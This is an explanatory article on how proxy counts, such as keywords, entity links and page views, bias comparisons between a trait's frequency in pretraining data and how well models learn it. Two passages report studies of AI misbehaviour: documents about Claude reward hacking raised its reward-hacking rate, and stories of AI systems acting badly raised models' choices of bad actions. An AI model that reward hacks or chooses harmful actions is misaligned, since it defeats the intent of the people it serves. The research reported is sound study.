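# How the choice of proxy biases comparisons between a trait's frequency in training data and how well models learn it

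## Comparing what is in the training data with what a model learns

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training a large language model. The developer runs the model through a very large body of text, called the pretraining corpus, and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) a little better. Much of what the model later knows and does comes from that corpus, so researchers count how often something appears there, test how well the model learned it, and plot the two against each other.

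Researchers may compare how often a fact or a trait appears in training data with how well a model learns it. A program can count a fact, such as the city of Dante's birth, fairly directly by searching the text for the names in it. No word or name marks every passage that shows a trait such as flattery, caution or a political leaning, so researchers count a proxy instead, which may be a keyword, a topic or a label assigned by another program. Counts based on a proxy are always wrong to some degree, so a link between measured frequency and behavior may come from the counting errors and have little to do with the model.

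### Corpora and documents

Training data is usually counted in documents, such as web pages, academic papers, code files and encyclopedia articles. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, publishes one of the largest open collections, the *Dolma 3 Pool*. It contains 9.97 billion documents, about 97% of them web pages, with a total of 9.31 trillion tokens.

Documents vary widely in length. Dividing Ai2's token totals by its document totals gives averages of roughly 550 tokens for an encyclopedic entry, 840 for a web page and 9,600 for an academic PDF. A document count gives each of these equal weight. It also counts a page that flatters its reader in one sentence the same as a page that flatters throughout. Researchers accept this because documents are easy to define and count, but the number of documents containing a trait is a less precise measure of a model's exposure to it than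 it seems.

### Why researchers plot behavior against frequency

One aim of these comparisons is to explain a model's behavior. If a model flatters its users and flattering text is common in its training data, the data may be the cause, but common things also differ from rare things in other ways. Rare facts, for example, might be inherently harder to learn. For this reason, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, went beyond plotting accuracy against frequency and trained a second model with selected documents removed.

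Another aim is to predict how a model will behave if it is trained on a new corpus. A developer who trusts the curve can estimate this before paying for the training run, which can be expensive. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that training one 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour.

Developers also want to know which data to add or remove. Ai2's announcement of the same family of models, *Olmo 3*, presents a tool that traces a model's output back to matching training text so that people can adjust the data.

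How much a bad count matters depends on its use. A forecast can still be accurate if the count is wrong by the same factor in the old corpus and the new one. That consistency doesn't help with a plan to delete data, because the developer deletes only the documents that were counted. The error is hardest to notice in an explanation, where the plot looks normal but misleads readers about how much exposure the model needed.

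### The terms, with a hotel manager's letters

A *trait* is a way of behaving or writing that a model can show across many subjects. People have traits in the same sense. For example, a habitual complainer complains about the food, the trains and the weather.

An *expression of a trait* is a passage of training text that shows the trait, under a stated definition of what counts as showing it. Suppose a hotel manager wants to know how many of 1,000 guest letters contain a complaint, which she defines as any remark that something should have been better. "The soup was lukewarm" is an expression of complaining, while "We arrived on Tuesday" is not. It is unclear whether "Next time we will ask for a quieter room" counts, so she has to decide how to treat such remarks before she starts counting.

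A *proxy* is something observable that someone counts in place of the thing of interest. The manager has no time to read 1,000 letters, so she searches them for the word "disappointed". The search returns 60 letters, of which 50 are complaints. The other 10 contain sentences like "we were not disappointed". If she had read all the letters, she would have found 200 complaints. The remaining terms describe how her search compares with that full reading.

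| Term | Meaning | In the manager's letters |
|---|---|---|
| True frequency, written f | Share of documents that express the trait under the stated definition | 200 of 1,000, or 20% |
| Proxy count, written f-hat | Share of documents that the proxy flags | 60 of 1,000, or 6% |
| Recall, also called sensitivity | Share of true expressions that the proxy flags | 50 of 200, or 25% |
| Precision | Share of flagged documents that truly express the trait | 50 of 60, or about 83% |
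| False-positive rate | Share of documents without the trait that the proxy flags anyway | 10 of 800, or 1.25% |

f and f-hat are shares, so multiplying either by the corpus size gives a number of documents, which is often easier to picture.

Precision and the false-positive rate both depend on wrong flags but divide by different totals, so a proxy with a low false-positive rate can still have low precision when the trait is rare in a large corpus. Suppose a proxy wrongly flags one in every ten thousand documents that lack the trait. In a corpus of ten billion documents, it produces about a million wrong flags. If the trait has a hundred thousand true expressions, the wrong flags outnumber them by about ten to one.

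The manager's search gives her only the 60. To learn about the 200, someone has to read the letters or a fair sample of them. Similarly, a computer can calculate f-hat for a corpus in hours or weeks, but f is unknown until people estimate it by applying the definition to actual documents.

*Learnability* is how strongly a trained model shows a fact or trait on a stated test after a given amount of exposure. A small child may hear "dog" and "cupboard" equally often for a month but say only "dog". "Dog" is then more learnable if the test is saying the word aloud. Another test, such as pointing to the right object, might show no difference, so a claim about learnability means little unless the researcher names the test.

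Learnability compares a model's behavior with its exposure to a trait in the training data, so an error in measuring exposure biases the learnability estimate in the opposite direction. If a researcher undercounts the exposure, the trait looks easier to learn than it is.

The *fact count* is the number of documents that mention all the entities in a fact, such as Dante and Florence. The *frequency–behavior relationship* is the curve or correlation that links frequency in the training data to a measured behavior of the model.

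### The logarithmic axis

Plots of this kind nearly always put frequency on a logarithmic axis. Equal distances on this axis represent equal ratios, rather than equal differences as on an ordinary axis, so 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 are evenly spaced.

The main reason for using a logarithmic axis is that some facts appear in a handful of documents and others in more than a hundred thousand. On an ordinary ten-centimetre axis ending at 100,000, all counts up to 1,000 fall within the first millimetre. On a logarithmic axis of the same length, running from 1 to 100,000, they take up six centimetres. Kandpal and colleagues also group their questions on a logarithmic scale, averaging the model's accuracy over questions with 1 to 10 relevant documents, then 10 to 100, and so on.

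Another reason to use a logarithmic axis is that one more document about a bridge probably matters a good deal if the model has seen only five, but hardly at all if it has seen fifty thousand. When each tenfold increase in documents brings a similar improvement, the points on a logarithmic axis lie near a straight line, which is easy to fit and compare.

On a logarithmic axis, counting errors that would be obvious in a table can look small. A tenfold undercount moves a point only one step to the left, and a hundredfold undercount moves it two, whatever the true count. If every trait is undercounted by the same factor, all the points shift equally and the slope stays the same, but the slope can change if the factor varies between traits.

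A logarithmic axis also cannot show zero. Kandpal and colleagues discard questions with a count of zero, reasoning that a zero probably reflects an error in recognising the entities. For a trait counted by keyword, a zero may only mean that writers who show the trait never use that word. Leaving the trait out then removes the case in which the keyword was the worst proxy.

### One million documents each

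Suppose a corpus of ten billion documents contains one million that give Paris as the capital of France and one million in which one person flatters another. A model trained on this corpus names the capital correctly in 80% of test questions and flatters the user in 80% of test conversations. If the two scores are comparable, which is a separate question, then by the true frequencies the model learned the fact and the trait equally well from equal exposure.

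The researcher does not know the true frequencies. To count the fact, she searches for documents that name both Paris and France. Suppose this gives the correct count of one million. For flattery, she searches for the phrase "what a brilliant question". People flatter in many other ways, so her search finds only 1% of the flattering documents, which is 10,000. All of these are real cases of flattery, so the precision is perfect and a spot check would reassure her. But her estimate f-hat is 0.0001%, when the true frequency f is 0.01%.

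Her plot shows the fact and the trait learned equally well, though the trait's measured frequency is a hundred times lower. That whole difference comes from the search phrase. It is therefore not evidence that a model needs a hundred times fewer examples to pick up flattery than to learn a capital city, or that manners of speaking spread through a model from very few examples.

Acting on the plot makes the comparison more misleading. If a developer deletes the 10,000 documents that contain the phrase and trains again, 990,000 flattering documents remain in the corpus, and the new model will very likely flatter about as much as the old one. A recount with the same phrase now returns zero, so a naive reader would conclude that the model learned to flatter without any examples.

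Counting more text would not have helped her. With ten times as many documents, she would still have found only 1% of the flattery, and her error bars would have narrowed around the wrong number because they reflect only chance variation. Other proxies overcount. If she had counted every page on a topic where flattery is common, such as customer service, she might have flagged far more documents than actually contained it, and flattery would have looked hard to learn.

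### Which corpora anyone can count

Comparing a trait's count with what a model learns requires the training text and a model trained on it. Few such pairs are available. *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026), a study of how models learn about categories, uses Pythia and Olmo 3 because they are among the few model families with public data, public intermediate checkpoints and base models in several sizes.

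Pythia is a 2023 suite of models trained on the Pile, 825 gigabytes of mostly English text from 22 sources. Mun and colleagues use ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. These models are small and old by 2026 standards. *Pythia* (2023) stresses that they were all trained on the data in the same order, which makes it easier to separate the effect of size from the effect of exposure.

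Olmo 3 is the more current choice, with base models of 7 and 32 billion parameters and a corpus called Dolma 3. Ettinger and colleagues distinguish the data pool, which is everything they collected and cleaned, from the data mix, which is what the model was trained on. The mix for the first stage has about 5.9 trillion tokens, drawn from a pool of more than 9 trillion, and may repeat some documents. A document that appears once in the pool may therefore have been used in training several times or never. There also seems to be more than one mix. Ai2's description of the pool links to a 6-trillion-token mix for both model sizes, while the *OLMo* entry in the independent European Open Source AI Index lists one of 5.5 trillion tokens for the 32-billion model. Comparing counts with behavior therefore requires knowing which mix was used for the model being tested.

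After pretraining on the main mix, the Olmo 3 base models train on another 100 billion tokens of selected material, including instructions and worked reasoning, and then on long documents. The chat versions are trained further on example conversations and on preferences between answers. A count over the main mix leaves out these later stages, which could matter a great deal for a trait like flattery. Ai2 has released the later datasets and the checkpoints from each stage, so a researcher can also count the trait in those datasets, or test the model before it trains on them. Ettinger and colleagues name Marin, Apertus and K2-V2 as other fully open models.

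*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) describes tools that count and search terabytes of text, and *Infini-gram mini* (2025) offers a public website that counts exact matches across 45.6 terabytes. These tools count strings precisely. *What's In My Big Data?* also lists toxic language among its exact counts, but only the number of flags is exact. It doesn't measure how many flagged passages are toxic or how many toxic passages have no flag.

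Outsiders cannot count anything in the training data of most commercial models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on five questions about their training data: its size, its languages, its subject areas, whether any third party has access, and whether an outsider could replicate it. The average score was 15%. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored zero, and only IBM got credit for all five. Developers often release a model's weights but not its data, as *OLMo* (2024) points out. To include GPT-3, whose training data OpenAI has not published, Kandpal and colleagues scaled up counts from a smaller public corpus and put the results in an appendix with a warning about the uncertainty.

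## Counting facts by the entities a document mentions

To measure how often a fact appears, Kandpal and colleagues count the documents that mention both the main entity in a question and the entity that answers it. They first circulated this method in 2022, and many later studies use or adapt it.

### From a question to a count

The method starts with an entity linker, a program that finds names in text and matches each one to an entry in a reference database, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" both lead to the entry for Dante Alighieri. Kandpal and colleagues ran the DBpedia Spotlight linker on five corpora, including the Pile and Wikipedia, and stored a list of the documents that mention each entity. Processing the 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a 128-core machine.

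The researchers took questions with known answers from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and Natural Questions, which consists of queries that people typed into Google. Their example is "In what city was the poet Dante born?", with "Florence", "City of Florence" and "Italy" as accepted answers. They ran the linker on the question and its answers together. The most common entity among the accepted answers, here Florence, became the answer entity. They paired it with whichever entity in the question shared the most documents with it, here Dante Alighieri. A question that names many entities therefore gets the largest of the possible counts, which may inflate its count a little.

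The researchers then count the documents that appear on both lists. This step relies on Elsahar and colleagues' 2018 observation that a text that mentions the subject and object of a relation often also states the relation.

### Accuracy rises with the count

Kandpal and colleagues tested language models on the questions without giving them any text to consult. BLOOM-176B, which has 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when the fact count was around 10 and more than 55% when it was around 10,000. The GPT-Neo models, which the research group EleutherAI trained on the Pile, showed the same pattern. Accuracy also rose with model size. On questions with a fact count above 100,000, BLOOM-176B scored over four times as high as the BLOOM model with 560 million parameters.

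The order of the questions from rare to common hardly depended on the corpus. Rank correlations, which equal 1 when two orderings agree completely, ranged from 0.87 to 0.97 between pairs of corpora. A researcher who can't access a model's own training text may get a decent ordering from a similar corpus. However, some of the agreement could come from the linker, because it probably misidentifies many of the same names in all five corpora.

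To check whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, the researchers took Natural Questions items that five people had answered and scored each person against the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which is the opposite of the models' trend. But the people had the relevant text in front of them, so this result suggests that the rare questions aren't confusing or badly worded, not that people would find them easy from memory.

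The retraining experiment is more convincing. Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a web corpus. They then picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each tenfold range of fact counts, deleted every document that counted toward any of them, and retrained the model from scratch. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many documents before the deletion but barely changed on those with few, most of which the first model had already gotten wrong.

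The deletion removed about 30% of the corpus, so the second model trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse in general. The researchers respond by looking only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but a general decline would affect those questions too. A comparison with questions whose documents stayed in the corpus would have separated the effect of deleting relevant documents from the general decline. Still, a slight overall decline is unlikely to explain a large drop concentrated in the high-count questions.

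The drop is also a rough check on the linker's recall. If the linker had missed most of the documents that state these facts, they would have stayed in the corpus, and the second model could have learned the facts from them.

### What the count wrongly includes, and the zeros

A document can mention the right entities without stating the fact, so this count is a proxy too. Kandpal and colleagues took 300 TriviaQA questions, picked one counted document at random for each, and read it. Of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% were partly relevant, such as one that names the architect of the Chrysler Building but omits another detail the question asks about. The precision is therefore 33%, or 60% if partly relevant documents are included. The researchers read only documents that the method had flagged, so the check gives no estimate of recall.

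One problem is that two entities can be related in more than one way. Florence was Dante's birthplace and the city that exiled him. "Which city exiled Dante?" would get the same fact count as a question about his birthplace, even if far more documents state one fact than the other.

Kandpal's practice of discarding questions with a count of zero is reasonable for trivia, but it excludes many cases when the names are obscure. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) tested whether models answer the same question correctly under different names for the same entity. They followed Kandpal's linking method and kept only cases in which the linker had found the entity under that name at least once. On the Pile, this left 4,284 of 30,560 cases, or 14%. The reported correlations describe only these cases and may not hold for the rest.

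*NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) keeps questions with a count of zero, meaning those for which no supporting document was found. The study used nanochat, a family of small models trained on a corpus of 97 million educational web documents. For each question, the researchers retrieved the 100 most promising documents, searched them for the answer string, and had another language model judge whether the surrounding passage answered the question. For Natural Questions, 73.9% of the questions had the answer string in at least one retrieved document, but only 66.2% had a document that also passed the second check. One question that failed the second check was about who won a basketball title. The answer, "South Carolina", appeared in the corpus, but in a report of a different game.

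A nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters correctly answered 19.6% of the supported questions and 0.8% of the unsupported ones. If the search had missed many documents with the answers, the model would probably have got more of the unsupported questions right. Among supported questions, the larger models were more than twice as accurate on questions with 51 or more confirmed documents as on questions with 1 to 5. The relationship Kandpal found therefore also appears with a much cleaner count, although over a shorter range, since no count here can exceed 100. The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, showed no such rise and answered almost nothing correctly.

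### Counting one entity, or its readers

Counting the documents that mention Dante, or those that mention Florence, takes less work than counting the documents that mention both. Kandpal and colleagues tried both single-entity counts. Each correlated with accuracy over the full set of questions, but the correlation disappeared among questions whose two entities shared fewer than five documents. Their explanation is that common entities tend to share documents with many others, so a single-entity count correlates with accuracy only because it correlates with the joint count. Accuracy in that group is also low, which leaves less variation for any count to correlate with.

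*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern when it measured how close OLMo models come to representing a relation, such as that between a country and its largest city, as a linear step from one entity to the other. This measure correlated more strongly with the joint count (0.82) than with the count for the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59).

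Page views are a more distant proxy. They record how often people open an entity's Wikipedia page, and anyone can look them up without access to the training data, so they are attractive for studying commercial models. But they measure readers' interest, so a television series about a medieval queen can multiply her page views without changing a corpus that is already finished. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025, *LMEnt*) trained models on English Wikipedia and compared how well page views and entity counts tracked their accuracy. The number of passages mentioning both entities in a fact tracked accuracy best, ahead of either entity's own count and of page views. The same held for models trained on broader data.

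Kumar, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Question-Answer Generation for Long-Tail Knowledge*, instead ranked entities by how many statements Wikidata, a public database of facts, holds about them. GPT-3 answered 26.5% of questions about entities with 15 to 100 statements and 22.1% about entities with fewer than three. That is a small gap for at least a sevenfold difference in the proxy. GPT-3 may depend little on frequency in this range, or the number of statements editors have entered may be a poor guide to the amount of training text about an entity. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), found that researchers also disagree about which knowledge is rare.

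### Exact search and its errors

Linking a corpus takes weeks, while infini-gram, an index of tokenized text, returns the number of exact matches for a sequence of tokens in about thirty milliseconds. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) uses it to count copies of sentences from books and treats each count as a minimum. The index misses a reprint with a curly quotation mark or a moved line break, because the token sequence is different. The public index for OLMo 2 also leaves out the last stage of pretraining. An index that is offline or has received a malformed query returns nothing as well, so the researcher has to confirm that the index was working before recording a zero.

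*Counting Clues* (2025) describes further practical limits on searching for two names together. Capital letters and a leading space change the tokens, so a search must include several variants of each name. The index finds two names together only if they are within 1,000 tokens of each other, so it misses some long documents that Kandpal's method would count. If either name occurs more than 500,000 times, the joint count is an estimate.

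Searching for an exact name can also return passages about something else, since "Buffalo" may mean a city, an animal or a football team. Gottesman and colleagues measured this on 1,000 entities in Wikipedia, using a language model to judge whether each passage referred to the entity. Their index combines hyperlinks placed by Wikipedia's editors, an entity linker, and a program that works out what phrases like "the team" refer to. More than 97% of the passages it returned were correct. As they took more search results, the share of correct passages fell to 84% for a search on the exact name and to 27% for a search that ignored capitalization and included every listed alias.

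Adding aliases to raise recall did more harm than good here. One listed alias for Buffalo is "City of Light", which most writers use for Paris. The index would probably do worse on ordinary web pages, because hyperlinks were its most valuable source and few websites link names so consistently.

In *Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) instead use infini-gram counts as an easily computed signal of whether a sentence written by a model is true. They checked 700 such sentences by hand. When the subject and object never occurred together in their copy of Wikipedia, 24% of the sentences were correct, and when the two occurred together at least 20 times, 81% were. The signal is useful on average, but many individual sentences are exceptions.

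### Why the relationship survived

Although the method's precision was only 33%, other researchers have found the same relationship using other corpora and cleaner counts. The method worked in large part because the counts span such a wide range. If a third of the counted documents state the fact, a count of 9,000 represents 3,000 documents that state it, which shifts the point by about half a power of ten on a logarithmic axis. The BLOOM result spans three powers of ten, and the full plot spans more. Errors alone could produce such a trend only if they differed by a factor of about a thousand between questions and also correlated with the model's accuracy.

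The errors are probably similar across questions, which also helps. One linker handled all the names under one rule, and errors that vary at random mostly flatten the curve. But Kandpal and colleagues report only average precision, which could well fall as counts rise, since two famous entities share many documents for unrelated reasons. Suppose precision were 60% at a count of 10 and 10% at a count of 10,000. The true counts would then be 6 and 1,000, so the 30-point rise in accuracy would span 2.2 tenfold increases instead of 3, or about 13 points per increase rather than 10. Frequency would still matter, but any estimate of how many documents a model needs would be wrong.

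The most important protection is that people can check the count. Two readers will nearly always agree on whether a document gives the city of Dante's birth, so Kandpal and colleagues could estimate their precision and Gu and colleagues could filter out false matches. The model's answer is almost as easy to check, and reading a small sample can reveal serious scoring errors. Kumar and colleagues read 100 answers that their automatic scoring had marked wrong and found that only 45 were plainly incorrect. Another 19 were too broad or too specific, such as "South Korea" where the answer key had "Seoul", and 9 were right but written differently.

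Some experiments set how often a fact appears in the training data instead of counting it. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, and mixed documents stating them into the training data at chosen rates. Without these documents, the models did no better than chance on multiple-choice questions about the facts. Accuracy rose roughly logarithmically with the number of documents, quickly at first and then more slowly. Because the researchers set the exposure themselves, a counting error can't explain this curve.

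### Where the defence fails

Counting entities works less well when a text refers to an entity without naming it. A biography may call Dante "the poet" for pages, and another text may place his birth in "the city on the Arno". Counting by document reduces this problem somewhat, since a document about Dante will usually name him at least once, but counting by smaller units misses more. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts a fact only when both entities occur in the same sentence. This excludes many documents that mention the two for unrelated reasons, but it also excludes sentences like "he was born in Florence", which don't name Dante.

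A passage that refers to an entity without naming it perhaps shouldn't count in full. Gottesman and colleagues found that, among facts with more than ten passages that referred to both entities, those their model answered correctly had a somewhat higher proportion of passages naming both outright. The gap was widest for the most frequent facts. If models learn more from explicit mentions, two facts with equal counts can provide different amounts of useful exposure.

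The name used in the test question also matters. Nishida and colleagues found that Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. In a preliminary test, changing only the name turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, in 23.7% of question pairs. When a question used an entity's usual name, the count over all its names predicted accuracy better than the count for that name alone, which supports Kandpal's decision to link entities instead of matching strings. For less common names, both counts helped predict accuracy. A low score may therefore mean that the model has learned the fact but doesn't connect it with the name in the question.

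Entity counts are harder to use for languages other than English. Kandpal and colleagues counted only the English part of BLOOM's multilingual corpus. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 1,197 facts in 12 languages and searched its corpus for each pair of names as written in each language. The logarithm of the count had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability of a correct answer, but the relationship was less clear within single languages. For each language, the paper identified the count that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Only 7 correct answers fell below that count in English, compared with 209 in Arabic and 384 in Catalan. The counts for some languages also overlap because some names are spelled the same way, such as "France" and "Paris" in English and French.

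Liu and colleagues attribute most of these surprising successes to knowledge the model acquired in English. Results from Gaber and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. They measured how much a document in one language helps a model answer a question in another, as a percentage of how much a document in the question's language would help. Between English and Arabic, the figure was 0.9% in a small model. The highest they report for ordinary bilingual training was 5.9%, in a 7-billion-parameter model. They then trained models on two copies of English that used separate sets of tokens, and almost nothing carried over. When matching tokens shared half of their internal representation, the figure rose to 82.7%.

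This fits Liu's results for Catalan, which shares many names and word parts with English, better than those for Arabic. Many of the surprising successes involved relations with few possible answers, such as a country's continent, where a model can do well by guessing. The string search may also have missed some forms of the Arabic names. However, Liu and colleagues found that the model's representations of a question and its English version were more similar for these successes than for the low-count questions it got wrong. Invented facts in smaller training runs may also spread less easily than real ones. Nobody has yet established how much of the exposure behind an Arabic answer comes from English documents, so the right count for that answer is unknown.

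A model could also infer a fact that no document states. If some training documents place a town in Tuscany and others place Tuscany in Italy, the model may name the town's country correctly even though the fact's count is zero. Gu and colleagues found 0.8% accuracy on unsupported questions, which suggests that a model with 1.9 billion parameters rarely did this. Larger models may do it more often, and better entity linking wouldn't reveal it, because there is no document to find.

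## What counts as an expression of a trait

A researcher has to define flattery before counting it, whereas anyone can search for documents that name both Dante and Florence without defining either. The researcher must decide whether a gushing thank-you letter is flattery, whether a novel about a flatterer contains any, and whether an essay on the subject counts. Sensible people will decide differently, and each definition gives a different true frequency. A proxy can only be judged against a particular definition, so nobody can check a study's proxy if the study doesn't state its definition.

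### Six documents on flattery

Suppose a corpus has six documents, and four researchers count the flattery in it. Anna searches for words that begin with "flatter". Ben counts documents about flattery. Carla counts any document in which somebody flatters somebody, in life or in fiction. David counts only documents in which the author, or a real speaker, flatters the person they are addressing.

| Document | Anna: keyword | Ben: topic | Carla: depicted behavior | David: author's own behavior |
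|---|---|---|---|---|
| A letter full of praise the writer doesn't mean | | | yes | yes |
| An essay condemning flattery | yes | yes | | |
| A novel whose flatterer comes to ruin | | yes | yes | |
| A service transcript in which the agent agrees too readily | | | yes | yes |
| A dictionary entry for "flattery" | yes | yes | | |
| A blunt disagreement | | | | |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Anna and David each pick two of the six documents, with no overlap. If David's definition is the one that matters, Anna's f-hat equals the true frequency f, but her precision and recall are both zero. Ben and Carla also pick the same number of documents as each other, but only the novel is on both lists. Someone who compared only the totals would conclude that both proxies are very accurate.

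None of these rules is wrong in itself. David's most resembles what the model does in the test, but experiments on what models learn from text make it less obvious that his is the best rule for a comparison with how often a model flatters its users.

### The unit of counting

The table counts each document once, but the novel might contain 40 flattering speeches, the letter three and the transcript five. The novel would then supply a third of the flattery Carla finds if she counts documents, but 83% (40 of 48 cases) if she counts passages. The unit also changes how much the other choices matter. If Carla leaves out fictional characters, her document count falls from three to two, while her passage count falls from 48 to eight.

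Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, faced the same choice when they measured the traits of AI agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps. They split 27,803 records of agents at work into 947,383 steps, then had a language model select up to three short quotes from each step and label the behavior in each quote.

They also counted a behavior as a trait only if it appeared consistently within a task, carried over to other tasks and differed between models. Only 79 of their 318 candidate measures passed. A document in a training corpus can rarely meet such a test, because it usually shows one act by an otherwise unknown writer. A count of flattering letters measures acts of flattery, including some by people who seldom flatter.

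Very small units lose context. The word "brilliant" may be flattery in a letter but not in a description of a diamond, and even a complete reply can teach a model different things depending on what came before it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on a small dataset of answers to math questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model picked up both habits. They then repeated the training with the same answers but put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every example. When tested without the instruction, this model answered in English, though still often in capitals. Both datasets contain the same number of Spanish answers, so counting them can't explain the difference.

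### Showing a trait and mentioning it

Philosophers of language distinguish using a word from mentioning it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) illustrates this with the word "bananas". A sentence about the fruit's peel uses the word, while a sentence about the word's seven letters only mentions it. Similarly, the flattering letter shows flattery, while the dictionary entry only mentions it. A reply that quotes an insult to object to it also only mentions the insult, but software that looks for harmful language may still flag the reply.

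Describing oneself is also a kind of mention. Someone who writes "I never flatter anyone" may still flatter the reader. Models' descriptions of themselves seem no more reliable. Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07, indistinguishable from zero, between how extraverted models rated themselves and how energetic their language was at work.

Mentions of a trait can affect a model's behavior, so a count can't simply leave them out. Hu, Wright and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested the effect of mentions in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task in a way that violates the intent of the request. The researchers generated one set of documents that describes Anthropic's model Claude as often reward hacking and another that describes it as never doing so. Both sets discuss the behavior without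 demonstrating it. In one of the most capable models, further training on the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, while training on the second lowered it to 3.5%.

The two sets had similar frequencies of keywords related to reward hacking, so a keyword count would have assigned them about the same exposure even though the behavior moved in opposite directions. David's rule would have found no expressions in either set, so it would have done no better. The researchers describe the work as preliminary, and one of their models showed no increase. They also used around 100 million tokens of concentrated discussion, and later, more realistic training removed the most harmful effects. Even so, the result indicates that a count can include every expression of a trait and still leave out text that shaped the behavior.

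### Authors, characters and approval

When a character in a novel flatters the king, readers don't attribute the flattery to the novelist. Whether training a model preserves this distinction between character and writer is an empirical question, and Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only the text about AI systems. For some models, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the training data, in which AI systems behaved badly or well. These included news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plot summaries. The narrators only describe what AI systems did, so a count of writers' own behavior would find nothing in these documents.

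The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions and recorded how often it chose the bad one. Without added documents, the model chose it 45% of the time. Stories of bad behavior raised this to 51%, and stories of good behavior lowered it to 9%. But the researchers had written these documents around the same scenarios as the test questions. On questions with no matching documents, stories of bad behavior made no difference (40% with or without them), while stories of good behavior still lowered the rate to 6%. Depicted behavior can therefore affect a model, though in this test stories of bad behavior had little effect beyond the scenarios they covered.

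The characters in these documents were AI systems, and the model had to act as one in the test. A human courtier in a novel may have less influence on how an assistant treats its users. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of approval. To find out whether a story that ends in a flatterer's ruin teaches a model to flatter or to avoid flattering, someone would have to keep the flattering speeches the same and change only the ending.

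Until someone has done that, it seems better to record the choices separately than to combine them into one yes-or-no label. A reader can note whether a passage shows the trait, who shows it, and whether the author approves. For the novel, the reader would note that a character flatters and that the author condemns the flattery. Anyone can then include the novel in a count or leave it out.

### Degree, and traits of not doing something

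Most traits come in degrees. Suppose readers score 1,000 letters for flattery from 0 to 10, and 300 letters score at least 2 while 40 score at least 6. The true frequency of flattery is then 30% with a cut-off of 2 and 4% with a cut-off of 6. Readers probably agree more often about blatant flattery, which is a reason to set the cut-off high, but mild flattery may still affect the model.

Restraint, caution and bluntness pose another difficulty, because they consist partly in not doing something. A soup recipe contains no flattery, but it would be odd to call it candid, because its writer had no occasion to flatter anyone.

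Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, solve this problem for tests of models. They wrote scenarios in which a user asks for advice on choosing between an action that shows a trait, such as impulsiveness, and one that shows its opposite. They kept the 2,262 of about 2,480 scenarios that three people agreed posed a real dilemma. A model's score in a scenario is the share of its 20 answers that recommend the action showing the trait. Answers that recommend the opposite action also count as evidence about the trait, because the model could have recommended either one.

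A count of training text could borrow this design by including only documents in which someone had an occasion to flatter. In the six-document corpus, those are the letter, the transcript and the blunt disagreement. Someone flattered in two of them and refrained in the third, so the rate of refraining is one in three. If every document without flattery by its author counted as refraining, the rate would be four in six, and two of those four would be an essay and a dictionary entry. The design requires another judgment call, about what counts as an occasion. Some traits may not fit it. Taubenfeld and colleagues started with 260 statements from personality questionnaires and dropped 105, such as "I sweat when anxious", mainly because they had no counterpart in giving advice.

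### Types of expression in LECAT

Mun and colleagues come closest to testing whether such distinctions matter in a real corpus. Their LECAT study covers associations that models learn about categories, such as that airplanes are fast, or the stereotype that Japanese people are hardworking. These associations aren't ways of behaving, but like traits they appear in text in many forms, so a researcher has to define what counts as expressing a given association.

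The study uses 199 pairs of a category and a feature. People supplied 100 of them in earlier research: 50 about objects, 34 stereotypes about nationalities and 16 about gender. The other 99 use features that the models tended to produce for the categories. For each pair, the researchers used pointwise mutual information (PMI) to compare how often the two words share a document with how often they would by chance. PMI is much like a fact count, adjusted for how common each word is.

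They also sampled up to 4,000 excerpts per pair and had a language model sort them into types of expression:

- *Repetition* states the association outright, as in a definition of a skyscraper as a tall building.
- *Instantiation* shows it in an individual, such as one particular empathetic woman.
- An *exception* lacks the feature without explanation, such as a small moose.
- A *strengthening context* gives a reason for the feature, such as a daily supply of charcoal that keeps ovens hot.
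- A *weakening context* gives a reason for its absence, such as rust on a blunt knife.

One of the researchers labelled 115 excerpts by hand and agreed with the language model on 95 of them, or 83%.

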